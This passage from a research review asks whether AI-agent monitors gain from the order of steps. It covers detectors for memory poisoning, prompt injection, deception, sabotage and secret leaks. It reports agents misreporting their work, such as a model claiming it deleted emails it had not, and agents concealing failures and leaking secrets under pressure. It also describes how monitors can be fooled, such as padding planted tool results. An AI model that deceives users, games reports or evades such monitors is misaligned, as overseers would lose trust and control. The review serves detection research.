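With an estimated D of 3.5 and one false alarm per 100 tokens, this gives a delay of 1.3 tokens. Real detectors were much slower on the RAGTruth texts. A linear classifier that scored each token separately took an average of 30.8 tokens, and a nonlinear one took 17.9. Adding a CUSUM to the nonlinear classifier reduced the delay to 13.4 tokens, and a forward-reading GRU with a CUSUM took 11.5.

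Most of the improvement therefore came from better scores for single tokens. Accumulating the scores saved about 4.5 tokens, and the GRU saved another 1.9, which was within the margin of error. A GRU trained on shuffled tokens took 15.6 tokens, so using order saved the GRU about four. Itkin concludes that order isn't needed to match the GRU, because the nonlinear classifier with a CUSUM came close. But the CUSUM also uses order, since its result depends on which scores are next to each other. The best detector that didn't use the order of the scores was the nonlinear classifier alone, at 17.9 tokens.

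These delays cover only the hallucinations each detector caught, 40% for the nonlinear classifier and 24% for the GRU with a CUSUM, so the averages describe different sets of texts. The limit of one false alarm per 100 tokens is also loose. The texts average about 120 tokens, so at that rate, independent false alarms would flag 70% of clean texts. Flagging only 1% would require a rate about 100 times lower.

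Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, applied a CUSUM to agents' steps. The monitor uses records of each step, such as its text, tool call and errors, rather than activations. A recurrent network trained on healthy runs predicts the next step, and the CUSUM adds up the prediction errors that exceed their normal level. Dubey compared this monitor with a detector that measures how unusual each step is but doesn't add up the results across steps.

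The benefit was larger when more steps followed the start of a failure. Across 1,002 runs with deliberately introduced failures, the CUSUM monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when at most three steps followed, 14 points higher with four to eight, and 40 points higher with nine or more. The recurrent network may account for part of this.

On 1,882 trajectories from another project, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.745 but detected only 4.8% of failures at a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs. When a run continued for at least nine steps after the failure began, the monitor detected 51% of failures, compared with 17% for the detector without accumulation. Only 7% of failures were followed by that many steps. In 61% of all failures, the run ended within three steps, and neither method detected any of those.

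## Anomaly detectors that read actions and logs

Activations reflect the text before them, but a log entry may contain only the name of a tool. If an agent reads a secret and later sends an email, the entry "send email" contains no information about the secret. Order might therefore help detectors that read logs more than it helps detectors that read activations. The published results support this only weakly, partly because none of the main experiments isolates the effect of order.

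### When every session has the same order

Order can separate harmful sessions from harmless ones only if it differs between them. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, studied an attack in which someone plants a false rule in an agent's long-term memory. In a later session, the agent looks up the rule with one tool and emails the attacker with another. The detector uses the names, order and counts of the tool calls, but not what the agent looked up or wrote.

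The main dataset has 2,520 attacked sessions, and the attack succeeded in 1,919 of them. One rule flags any session in which the agent looked something up in memory before sending an email. It flagged 1,879 of the successful attacks and 40 of the 601 other sessions, for an AUROC of 0.956. In every session with both actions, the lookup came first, because the agent has to retrieve the attacker's address before it can send the email. A rule that ignored order and only checked whether both actions occurred would therefore have flagged the same sessions.

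A random forest with 19 features, several of which describe order, raised the AUROC to 0.990. But the sessions contained only 22 distinct combinations of feature values, and a lookup table with the most common label for each combination did equally well. When Leong tested on combinations absent from training, accuracy fell to 76%, the same as a detector would get by calling every attack successful.

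Harmless sessions often have the same order, because users ask agents to look up a contact and then write to them. In tests with 13 models, the rule had false positive rates between 25% and 58%. Order provided a full bit of information in the secret-and-email example because the harmless sessions had the email first. Here the lookup comes first in both kinds of session, so order adds no information beyond the fact that both actions occurred.

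A log can also omit one of the two events, because some agent software inserts stored memories into the model's input without a tool call. In a test with GPT-4.1, the detection rule flagged all 39 attacks when the agent had to call a tool to read its memory, but none of 57 when the software supplied the memory automatically. An activation monitor might still detect the missed attacks, because the model processes the planted rule either way.

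### Counts of system calls

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* tests order at a lower level, in the system calls that an agent's tools make. Its 4,047 sessions contain about 3,500 recorded events each. The researchers trained five detectors and tested each on families of attack that were absent from its training data:

| Detector | Input | Order it receives | Average AUROC |
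|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, trained on harmless sessions only | All calls | Full | 0.517 |
| BERT with attention pooling | All calls, in windows | Within each window | 0.553 |
| Set Transformer on tokens | All calls | None | 0.576 |
| Set Transformer on events | All calls | None | 0.578 |
| BERT on a summary | Mostly counts | None | 0.836 |

A Set Transformer is an attention network whose output does not depend on the order of its inputs. The summary lists how often each type of call occurred, how many different files the session touched, and which network addresses and temporary files it used.

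The researchers conclude that counts and rates capture what distinguishes the attacks, and that order adds nothing that a model treating the calls as an unordered set could not recover. The results support the first claim well. A Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on the same summaries scored 0.922, so a detector can do very well here without the order of the calls.

The second claim is much weaker. The counts in the summary come from the same calls that the Set Transformers received, and counting does not require order, so a set model could in principle have learned those counts and come much closer to 0.836. Some of the gap may come from the addresses and file names, which the summary spells out, but the Set Transformers evidently failed to use helpful information in their input. If detectors this close to chance can't learn to count, their failure to benefit from order is weak evidence that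 order isn't useful. The ranking also varies by attack family, with the BERT detector with windows beating both Set Transformers on two of the seven.

The LSTM is an even less direct test. It was trained only on harmless sessions, where it learned to predict the next call, and it flags unexpected calls as suspicious. Its low score may be due more to the lack of attack examples in its training than to any weakness of sequence models.

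The same study asked three Qwen language models to judge the sessions. Their average AUROC was 0.669 with the summary and 0.583 with the full log in chronological order. The researchers interpret this as further evidence that order does not help, but the full log is also far longer, and the models have to count events themselves. A closer comparison is a list of each distinct event with its count, which keeps the detail of the events but not their order. The list scored 0.592, almost the same as the chronological log, and the largest model did better with the log.

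A more informative experiment would keep the summary and add a few features that depend on order, such as whether a process contacted an outside address after opening a file of passwords. The study gives a very similar sequence as an example of how to recognise a successful attack. But order might add little if harmless sessions rarely contain both events. A detector could then flag the combination without checking which came first, as in Leong's data.

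### An advantage that disappears with new tools

The comparison by Abbasi and colleagues was more likely to show a benefit from order. They used AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic trajectories in which attackers plant instructions in tool results. One of their detectors, a logistic regression, receives the number of calls to each tool and ten other features, such as the number of steps and the length of the tool results. Another, a GRU, receives the same ten features and the names of the tools in order. The GRU had an AUROC of 0.936, against 0.879 for the logistic regression, a difference of 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.071).

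This is fairly good evidence for a sequence model, but the GRU can also combine features in ways that logistic regression cannot, and that ability accounted for about a third of the gain in Itkin's experiment. Abbasi and colleagues trained neither a GRU on shuffled calls nor a set model of similar size, so it is unknown how much of the GRU's gain comes from order.

The GRU also relied heavily on the length of tool results, which is unrelated to the order of the calls. Harmful trajectories in AgentDrift tend to have shorter tool results. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to each planted tool result without changing the sequence of tools, the GRU's detection rate fell from 68% to zero.

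The researchers then tested the detectors on tools they had not encountered in training, first by masking tool names and then by leaving out whole domains, such as banking or email. They also tested transfer to AgentDojo, whose trajectories come from real runs of several language models. The table gives AUROCs:

| Detector | Familiar tools | All names masked | New domains | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
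| Ten features only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.792–0.896 | 0.482 |
| Ten features and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 0.739–0.862 | 0.473 |
| GRU | 0.936 | 0.674 | 0.639–0.736 | 0.513 |
| GRU trained with some names masked | 0.943 | 0.794 | 0.747–0.870 | – |

With every name masked, the GRU receives the same "unknown tool" symbol at every step, so there is no order left to use. Ideally, it would score about 0.830 by using the ten other features. It scored only 0.674 because the symbol never appeared in training, which made its effect on the score arbitrary. Randomly masking a fifth of the names during training fixed most of the problem, so the drop is mainly a training fault and doesn't show that order is useless. But a sequence of names can only help if the detector recognizes the names. The GRU had already lost its lead over the tool counts when about half of the calls went to unfamiliar tools.

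On AgentDojo, every detector trained on AgentDrift was close to chance. A GRU trained on AgentDojo reached 0.840, against 0.797 for the tool counts, and the confidence intervals overlap. Whatever the GRU trained on AgentDrift had learned from the sequence of tools was apparently specific to AgentDrift.

AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta and trained on neither collection, did transfer. It prompts a language model to compare each new action with the user's request and the agent's earlier actions, and to flag any action that serves some other goal. Abbasi and colleagues ran it with Llama 3.3 70B and used the highest step score as the score for the trajectory. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930, which may be optimistic because Meta had already evaluated the prompt on that benchmark. Taking the maximum ignores the order of the step scores, but each score already reflects the earlier steps,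 as with a pointwise probe on activations.

### High scores on synthetic trajectories

Some detectors use an embedding of each step, a vector that represents the meaning of its text. In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), who also created AgentDrift, trained a small transformer on such embeddings, with each step's position added. The transformer had an F1 score (which combines precision and detection rate) of 0.983, compared with 0.678 for a simple baseline. The improvement was largest for attacks that leave few traces. The detection rate rose from 11% to 99% for attacks in which the agent obeys for a step or two and then returns to its task, and from 17% to 93% for attacks in which the agent obeys only after a delay.

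Pinjari and Saint-Germain attribute these gains to reading the sequence. But DriftNet also had the advantage of reading the text, while their baseline received only six numbers per trajectory, such as the number of steps and of suspicious keywords. On another split of AgentDrift, Abbasi and colleagues found that a logistic regression on words and pairs of neighbouring words, which captures almost nothing about the order of steps, did as well as their reimplementation of DriftNet (AUROC 0.999 versus 0.998).

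The data are easy to separate because the generator used different wording for different kinds of trajectory. For example, "2026" appears in 74% of the harmless training trajectories and in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones. With such clues, a detector can score close to 1 without using the order of steps or any sign of the attack itself.

DriftNet also labels each step, and this does require information from other steps, because the same planted instruction counts as an "injection point" if the agent later obeys it and as a "failed injection" if it doesn't. DriftNet labelled all 218 failed injections in the test set correctly. But a detector can tell the two apart by checking whether the agent obeyed anywhere in the trajectory, so even this result doesn't show that DriftNet needed the order of steps.

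*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) uses a GRU to compress the step embeddings into one vector. It trains the network to reconstruct the steps from that vector and to match the vector to the user's task. The detector's F1 scores were 0.88 and 0.94 on two synthetic test sets. Three standard anomaly detectors that received only the average of the step embeddings scored 0.69, 0.55 and 0.53 on the two sets combined. The two lower scores are worse than the 0.67 from flagging everything in a balanced test set.

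The standard methods were also not given the user's task, which seems to account for much of the gap. An earlier model that matched trajectories to tasks without a recurrent network scored about 0.82. The GRU version also scored 0.82 when trained only on matching, 0.75 when trained only on reconstruction, and 0.92 when trained on both. Training on reconstruction could make the network sensitive to unusual step orders, but it could also help the network detect steps that would be unusual in any position.

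The synthetic anomalies might have favoured an order-sensitive detector if they included reordered steps. GPT-5 was instructed to create them by inserting one to three wrong steps into good trajectories. Reordering wasn't part of the instructions, but GPT-5 did it in one of the two published examples. The original plan adds international calling and then upgrades a phone. The altered plan reverses these two steps and adds two irrelevant ones at the end. The reversal looks harmless, since a customer could want either order. Advani doesn't report how many of the other anomalies contain reordered steps.

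Length is probably a bigger problem. Inserting steps makes a trajectory longer, from four steps to six and from two to four in the published examples. Advani found that long valid trajectories also have higher reconstruction errors, so the network may give altered trajectories higher scores only because they are longer. The paper includes neither a length-only baseline, which would test this, nor a shuffled version of the network, which would test the role of order.

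The detector also caught 86% of the bad trajectories in one outside collection and 92% in another. Neither collection contains normal trajectories, so these results don't measure its false alarm rate.

### Finding the decisive mistake

Order seems more likely to matter when a detector has to find the step that caused a failure, because a mistake comes before its consequences. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, tested this on transcripts of several agents working together. StepFinder embeds the text of each step, passes the embeddings through a bidirectional LSTM, and then uses attention to compare the steps. The researchers replaced the LSTM with other networks and also removed it. The table gives the percentage of transcripts in which StepFinder identified the right step:

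| Network before the attention stage | 126 automatically generated transcripts | 58 hand-crafted transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM | 29.6 | 23.0 |
| Bidirectional GRU | 26.2 | 17.8 |
| Transformer | 26.5 | 16.7 |
| Forward LSTM | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| None | 25.1 | 12.6 |

Removing the bidirectional LSTM reduced the number of correct answers by about six in each set, so the evidence is weak. The forward LSTM did worse than using no network on the hand-crafted transcripts. It can't use later steps, which may be where a mistake becomes apparent.

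The version without an LSTM isn't order-blind either. StepFinder still measures how much each step differs from its predecessors, and it favours early steps by adding a multiple of

b_t = −(t − 1) / (T − 1)

to the score of step t in a transcript of T steps. Removing this term alone lowered accuracy by 2.7 and 2.9 percentage points, so some of StepFinder's success comes from knowing that decisive mistakes tend to occur early. The table therefore measures the value of one component, and the value of order could be larger or smaller. To measure it, Zhu and colleagues would need a version that kept the attention stage but had no LSTM, no comparison with preceding steps and no preference for early ones.

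The linear probe that Zheng and colleagues trained on activations found the decisive mistake more often than StepFinder, even though it scored each step separately. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different training data and language models of different sizes. But we would expect this result if a good activation already contains much of the context that StepFinder has to reconstruct from separate embeddings.

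## What deception and scheming monitors have been shown to use

No one seems to have published a test that shuffles the steps given to an activation monitor for deceptive agents, or compared such a monitor with a model of similar size that ignores order. We have to infer what these monitors use from their designs and from experiments done for other purposes.

The closest test concerns ordinary reasoning. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) represents each sentence of a language model's written reasoning by an embedding of its activations, then fits a model that switches between several regimes, each with its own dynamics. With the sentences in their original order, this switching model predicted better than a single linear rule. When the researchers shuffled the sentences within each trace and refitted the switching model, it predicted worse than the linear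 rule in every setting.

The embeddings therefore have structure over time, but so does almost any sequence in which neighbours resemble each other. Honest and deceptive traces could both have that structure, in which case order would add nothing to what a monitor can learn from the unordered steps. The paper does compare models fine-tuned to reason with their base versions. The fine-tuned models stayed in one regime for longer, and the gap was larger in the original order than after shuffling for all 12 pairs of model and dataset. But how long a model stays in one regime depends on the order of its steps, so we would expect shuffling to shrink the gap.

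### An average that predicts a cover-up

The detector that Li and colleagues built predicts whether an agent will admit an obstacle or cover it up. It uses only the steps before the decisive one, which is the first step where the agent's behaviour reveals the outcome. The detector averages the activations over these steps at every layer and stacks the averages into one array, G. It then compares G with stored training trajectories, using a learned measure of similarity k. The researchers define the score as a difference between two statistical distances, which simplifies to

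score = 2 · [mean k(G, deceptive) − mean k(G, honest)] + constant

A trajectory scores high if it resembles the deceptive examples more than the honest ones. The similarity measure can be very complex, but its only input is an average over steps, so the readout does not use the order of the steps.

The detector had an AUROC of 0.894 on 500 test trajectories from Qwen3-14B when it used all the steps before the decisive one. An order-blind readout can therefore predict deception fairly well before it happens, although nobody knows how much an order-sensitive one would add. At the threshold the researchers used to decide when to intervene, the detector flagged 216 of the 250 deceptive trajectories, but also 48 of the 250 honest ones, a high false positive rate of 19%.

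In the flagged trajectories, Li and colleagues added the difference between average honest and average deceptive activations to the model's activations. This made 121 of the 216 deceptive runs honest, but 13 of the 48 honest runs stopped being honest. The difference was computed without information about order, and adding it was evidently enough to change what the agent does.

The detector may also have learned which tasks lead this model to lie. The researchers ran the agent at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely next token, so repeating a task should give nearly the same run. The honest and deceptive trajectories therefore probably come from different tasks. A training penalty discourages the detector from relying on differences between the five broad task types, but it does not cover differences between tasks of the same type.

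### Does the signal accumulate?

Li and colleagues also tested their detectors on parts of each trajectory. When they removed the seven steps just before the decisive one, the AUROC was 0.904, slightly higher than when they removed none. They then applied eight trained detectors to the first step alone, the first two steps, and so on. The average AUROC rose from 0.512 after one step to 0.800 after ten. They conclude that information about future deception becomes easier to recover as the agent works.

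Even if that conclusion is correct, it wouldn't make order useful to the monitor. Late steps that contain more evidence would raise the average by the same amount anywhere in the sequence. The rising curve also has several other possible causes.

One is that averaging more steps reduces noise. Suppose every step carries the same weak evidence, with independent, normally distributed noise. If δ is the gap between honest and deceptive steps in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then after k steps

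AUROC = Φ(δ√k / √2)

An AUROC of 0.80 after ten steps requires a δ of 0.38, which would give about 0.60 after one step. The observed AUROC after one step was only 0.512, so this simple model does not explain the whole rise.

The first step may contain less evidence because the agent has not yet tried the broken tool and has nothing to hide. The evidence could then appear suddenly in each run but at different steps, and the average curve would still rise smoothly. *The Point of No Return* (2026) fixes more and more of a model's written reasoning, samples many continuations from each point, and measures how often they end in deception. In its five environments, which include bluffing and used-car sales, the probability of deception could shift gradually or abruptly. Using this method after each step of an agent's run would show which kind of shift occurs there.

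The detectors could also be responsible, because they learned from averages over whole windows of steps and the researchers did not retrain them for each new length. A single step may look unlike the training data, so a detector could fail on it even if the step contains useful evidence.

The set of trajectories changes too. A trajectory with only six steps before the decisive one drops out when the window requires seven, and a trajectory with seven or fewer drops out when the last seven are removed. The published results suggest that this matters. Averaged over the eight detectors, the AUROC is 0.826 on windows with every step before the decisive one and 0.900 on windows with the last seven removed. It seems unlikely that the steps closest to the lie make it harder to predict. If longer trajectories are easier to classify, that would explain both trends, because only long trajectories remain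 when many steps are required or removed.

Most of the detectors fell to near chance at the eleventh step. This is most likely because few trajectories were left, since a signal that had been building for ten steps shouldn't disappear with one more. Following only the trajectories with at least ten steps before the decisive one, and retraining the detector at each length, would remove both problems.

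Trajectory length may itself be related to deception. In *LH-Deception* (2025), a simulation in which an agent works through 14 tasks for a supervisor, models with longer trajectories had higher deception rates. This comparison between models does not show that a given model's longer runs are more deceptive. A model that needs more attempts also has more opportunities to deceive. Another benchmark, AgentDecept, showed no consistent link between length and deception. Li and colleagues' average does not include the number of steps, but it may still reflect length because activations can encode position, so a length-only baseline would be worth adding.

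### The highest-scoring token

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on everyday tasks, such as email and shopping, under pressure to deviate from the user's request or overstate their success. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota and deleted no emails, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. A language model judged whether the agents' reports misled the user.

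To monitor these runs, the researchers replayed finished transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash. A linear probe on that model's activations scored each token of the agent's text, so the scores reflect how GLM-4.7-Flash processes the text, not what the agent itself computed. The highest token score became the trajectory's score, so the order of the token scores had no effect.

The probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 332 Gemini trajectories, of which 37 were positive. Its detection rate depended heavily on the threshold:

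| False positive rate on neutral turns | False claims detected |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

These false positive rates apply to single turns, while the detection rates apply to whole runs, which averaged 16 turns in the benchmark. If false alarms were independent, a monitor with a 2% rate per turn would flag 28% of harmless runs of that length, and one with a 5% rate would flag 56%. The true shares are probably lower because false alarms tend to cluster.

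Zhang and colleagues also trained probes for concealment and evasive wording. Combining all three added only two positive trajectories and lowered the AUROC to 0.943, so the results provide little evidence about those subtler forms of deception.

The benchmark's labels depend by definition on the order of steps. The judge counts an omission as concealment only if the agent already knew the missing fact when it wrote its report, and counts a false claim as resolved if the agent later corrects it. A monitor that uses the maximum score can handle the first condition if the activations at the report reflect the earlier failure, but it cannot handle the second because a high score on the false claim remains the maximum after the correction. An order-sensitive readout could learn to lower its score after a correction. How much this would help depends on how often agents correct themselves, which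 Zhang and colleagues do not report.

Order may also affect the agent's behaviour. The researchers took 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had deceived the user after receiving an authority's notice at the start, and reran them with the notice delivered later. When it arrived at turn 2, the model deceived the user in 12 of 23 runs. Early instructions may shape the agent's plan more than late ones, but some decline was likely in any rerun because the researchers had chosen tasks that led to deception the first time. Even if timing changes behaviour, a monitor may be able to detect the resulting lie without knowing when the notice came.

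### Two probes on the same tokens

Hollinsworth and colleagues came closer to a matched comparison. They used the same texts, tokens and layers to train their covariance probe, which ignores token order, and their small transformer, which encodes token positions. They then tested both on SHADE-Arena, where an agent has an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret instruction to do a harmful side task.

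| | Covariance probe | Small transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Can use token order | No | Yes |
| AUROC on validation texts (Qwen3.5-397B) | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| AUROC on SHADE-Arena (Kimi K3) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Trainable parameters (Kimi K3) | 5.5 million | 8.1 million |

At a 1% false positive rate on SHADE-Arena, the covariance probe had a higher detection rate than the other three probes on two of the three largest models. So there is no sign that the transformer gained from its ability to use order.

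However, both probes receive only the researchers' follow-up question and its prewritten answer. On SHADE-Arena, this text is the same after every step of every run, so the order of its words cannot distinguish sabotage from honest work. To test whether the probes use the order of steps, both would need the activations from the agent's own steps.

The question makes the language model attend to earlier parts of the session, which may be why a small probe is enough. On Kimi K3, a linear probe on the last token reached 0.89, a small neural network on the same token reached 0.94, and the two probes that used several tokens and combined the layers did better than both. On the other large models, all four probes scored within 0.05 of each other.

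The researchers label every step from the first harmful action onwards as positive, and the earlier steps of the same run as negative. This partly guards against a probe that detects only the secret instruction, since the agent has that instruction from the start. But it also puts positive steps later than negative ones within each sabotaged run. The training data are balanced for length and number of messages, but a baseline that uses only the step number would show whether position helps in the test.

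Another experiment shows that activations can contain information that is missing from the transcript. Two fine-tuned models denied having the same hidden goal, which only one of them had. With their reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a monitor could not use the order of the messages to tell them apart. The transformer probe still separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

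### Which call gives the secret away

A monitor that follows the whole trajectory seems well suited to catching an agent that gives in to repeated pressure. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026), one agent pressed another for a secret, such as a password-like token, for up to 20 rounds. The second agent's operator had told it never to share the secret, but it often gave in after refusing several times.

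A linear probe scored each of the target's model calls separately, using the activation at the last input token, before the model had written anything. Raghav compared each call only with other calls from the same scenario and round, so a score that depended only on the scenario and round would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The probe therefore could not beat chance just by recognizing the scenario or the round, a possibility the other experiments do not rule out.

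Raghav trained the probe for four different questions and tested it on scenarios that were absent from its training data:

| Question | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Will this call leak the secret? | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Will the next call leak it? | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Will a leak come in this round or the next? | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Will the agent ever leak it? | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The probe detected the leaking call but gave little warning beforehand. For Qwen3-32B, the median score jumped at the leak, while scores on earlier calls were mixed and noisy. This fits a sudden change better than a slow build-up. A gradual change might still show up in a readout that combines several calls, but Raghav did not test one.

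By contrast, Li and colleagues' detector reached 0.904 with seven steps removed. The difference may be partly due to the behaviour, since an agent that meets a broken tool may decide early to cover up the failure, whereas an agent under pressure may change its answer from one message to the next. The stricter comparison could matter just as much. Li and colleagues compared trajectories from different tasks, so a detector can do well by recognising tasks that tend to end badly.

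In this experiment, activations added little to the information already in the text. On separate test episodes with Qwen3-32B, the probe, whose activations reflected the entire conversation, had an AUROC of 0.98. A classifier that used only the words in the latest message, ignoring their order and the order of earlier messages, had an AUROC of 0.96.

The probe seems to benefit from one kind of short-range order. Scores were highest when the agent had just read the protected file, and a simple flag for "the file was just read" also did well. The flag depends on which step came just before the current one. The probe can use this information without memory because the file's contents are in the model's input. The probe did better than the flag, so it must have used something else too.

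At a threshold meant to flag 5% of calls in harmless control sessions, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks in the test episodes. It also raised at least one alarm in 59% of the sessions where the agent was under pressure but never leaked. Raghav suggests sending flagged calls to a reviewer with different information instead of stopping the agent at every alarm.

### The situation or the action

A probe can score well by detecting the circumstances that lead to bad behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. Raghav cites Fomin, David and LeVi (2026), who warn that probes for misaligned actions may do this. For example, suppose every bad run in a dataset contains a planted instruction and no harmless run does. A probe that detects the instruction would have a perfect AUROC, but it would also flag every agent that noticed the instruction and ignored it.

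Raghav compared leaking calls with calls in which the agent was under the same kind of pressure, which avoids the simplest version of this problem. The probe still did not detect the violation itself. When Raghav replayed leaking calls with the operator's rule changed to allow sharing, the median score did not change. In new runs, at least 97% of disclosures made right after the agent read the secret crossed the probe's threshold, whether or not the rule allowed them. Among disclosures made at other times, 61% of forbidden ones and 33% of permitted ones crossed it. But the permitted disclosures also involved no pressure, so the rule may not explain this difference.

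*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) studies reward hacking, where a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the intended task. It fine-tunes one version of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then uses activations from both to develop a monitor. This raises a similar difficulty, because the monitor could learn to recognise the fine-tuning, which affects a model's activations even when a particular answer is honest. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) combines a reward-hacking signal with the model's uncertainty and the context of each decision to estimate how risky an agent's next action is. The context could include information about earlier steps, but even if it improved the estimates, that would not by itself show that the order of the steps mattered.

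Scenario leakage occurs when runs of one scenario appear in both the training and test data, so a probe can use details of that scenario that are useless elsewhere. It can happen even when both classes contain the same situations. A small experiment on collusion illustrates this using 200 prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, half of which told an agent to collude. A linear probe on the last token had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.66 with random splits, depending on the layer, and about 0.55 to 0.60 at most layers when whole scenarios were left out of training.

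The drop is in the expected direction but hardly conclusive. Each of the 50 scenarios supplied only four prompts, and the AUROC varied so much between scenarios that its average has a standard error of about 0.05, larger than the average drop of 0.03. The stricter test also compares prompts only within a scenario, while the random splits compare prompts from different scenarios. The labels record what the prompt told the agent to do, so even a perfect score would not show that the probe could detect collusion.

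Scenario leakage could make the order of steps look useful for detecting deception when it is not. Suppose agents in one scenario always search the web before opening a file, agents in another do the reverse, and deception is more common in the first. A recurrent monitor could identify the scenario from the order of the steps and predict deception from the scenario. Shuffling the steps would then lower the monitor's AUROC, even though their order has nothing to do with whether a particular agent is lying. Testing the monitor on scenarios left out of training would expose the problem, as would comparing honest and deceptive runs only within the same scenario.

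### Deceptive questions from users

Some detectors look for deception by the user. Kumar and Cummings (2026), in *Evolving and Detecting Multi-Turn Deception using Geometric Signatures*, studied people who hide a dangerous aim behind a series of harmless-looking questions. Their detector uses embeddings that a separate sentence model computes from five questions, so it does not use the activations of the model that answers them.

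The detector computes seven features from these embeddings. They include how the questions surround the forbidden topic, the ratio of the shortest to the longest distance from it, and the average similarity between questions. Another feature, called linearity, sounds like a description of a path, but it comes from the covariance matrix of the embeddings:

linearity = (λ₁ − λ₂) / (λ₁ + ε)

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the matrix's two largest eigenvalues, which measure how far the points spread in their two main directions, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Five points along a line give the same value in any order. The other six features don't depend on order either, so the "geometric signature" describes how the questions are distributed, not the sequence they came in.

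The detector correctly classified 16 of 18 deceptive sets and 41 of 45 harmless ones. Most of the harmless sets came from general conversations, while the deceptive ones all concerned the same dangerous subject. The detector may therefore have learned to recognise questions that stay close to one topic. A harder test would include harmless questions that also stay close to one topic, such as those from a chemistry student.

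Human judges did respond to the order of the questions. Kumar and Cummings had 52 people rate how deceptive each set of questions seemed, usually with the questions shuffled but sometimes in the order a language model wrote them. Ratings differed significantly between the shuffled and original orders for sets from two of the three stages of prompt optimisation. This shows that order can influence suspicion, but not that it makes suspicion more accurate. People rated the harmless control sets as more deceptive when the questions were shuffled, so an unnatural order may itself have seemed suspicious.
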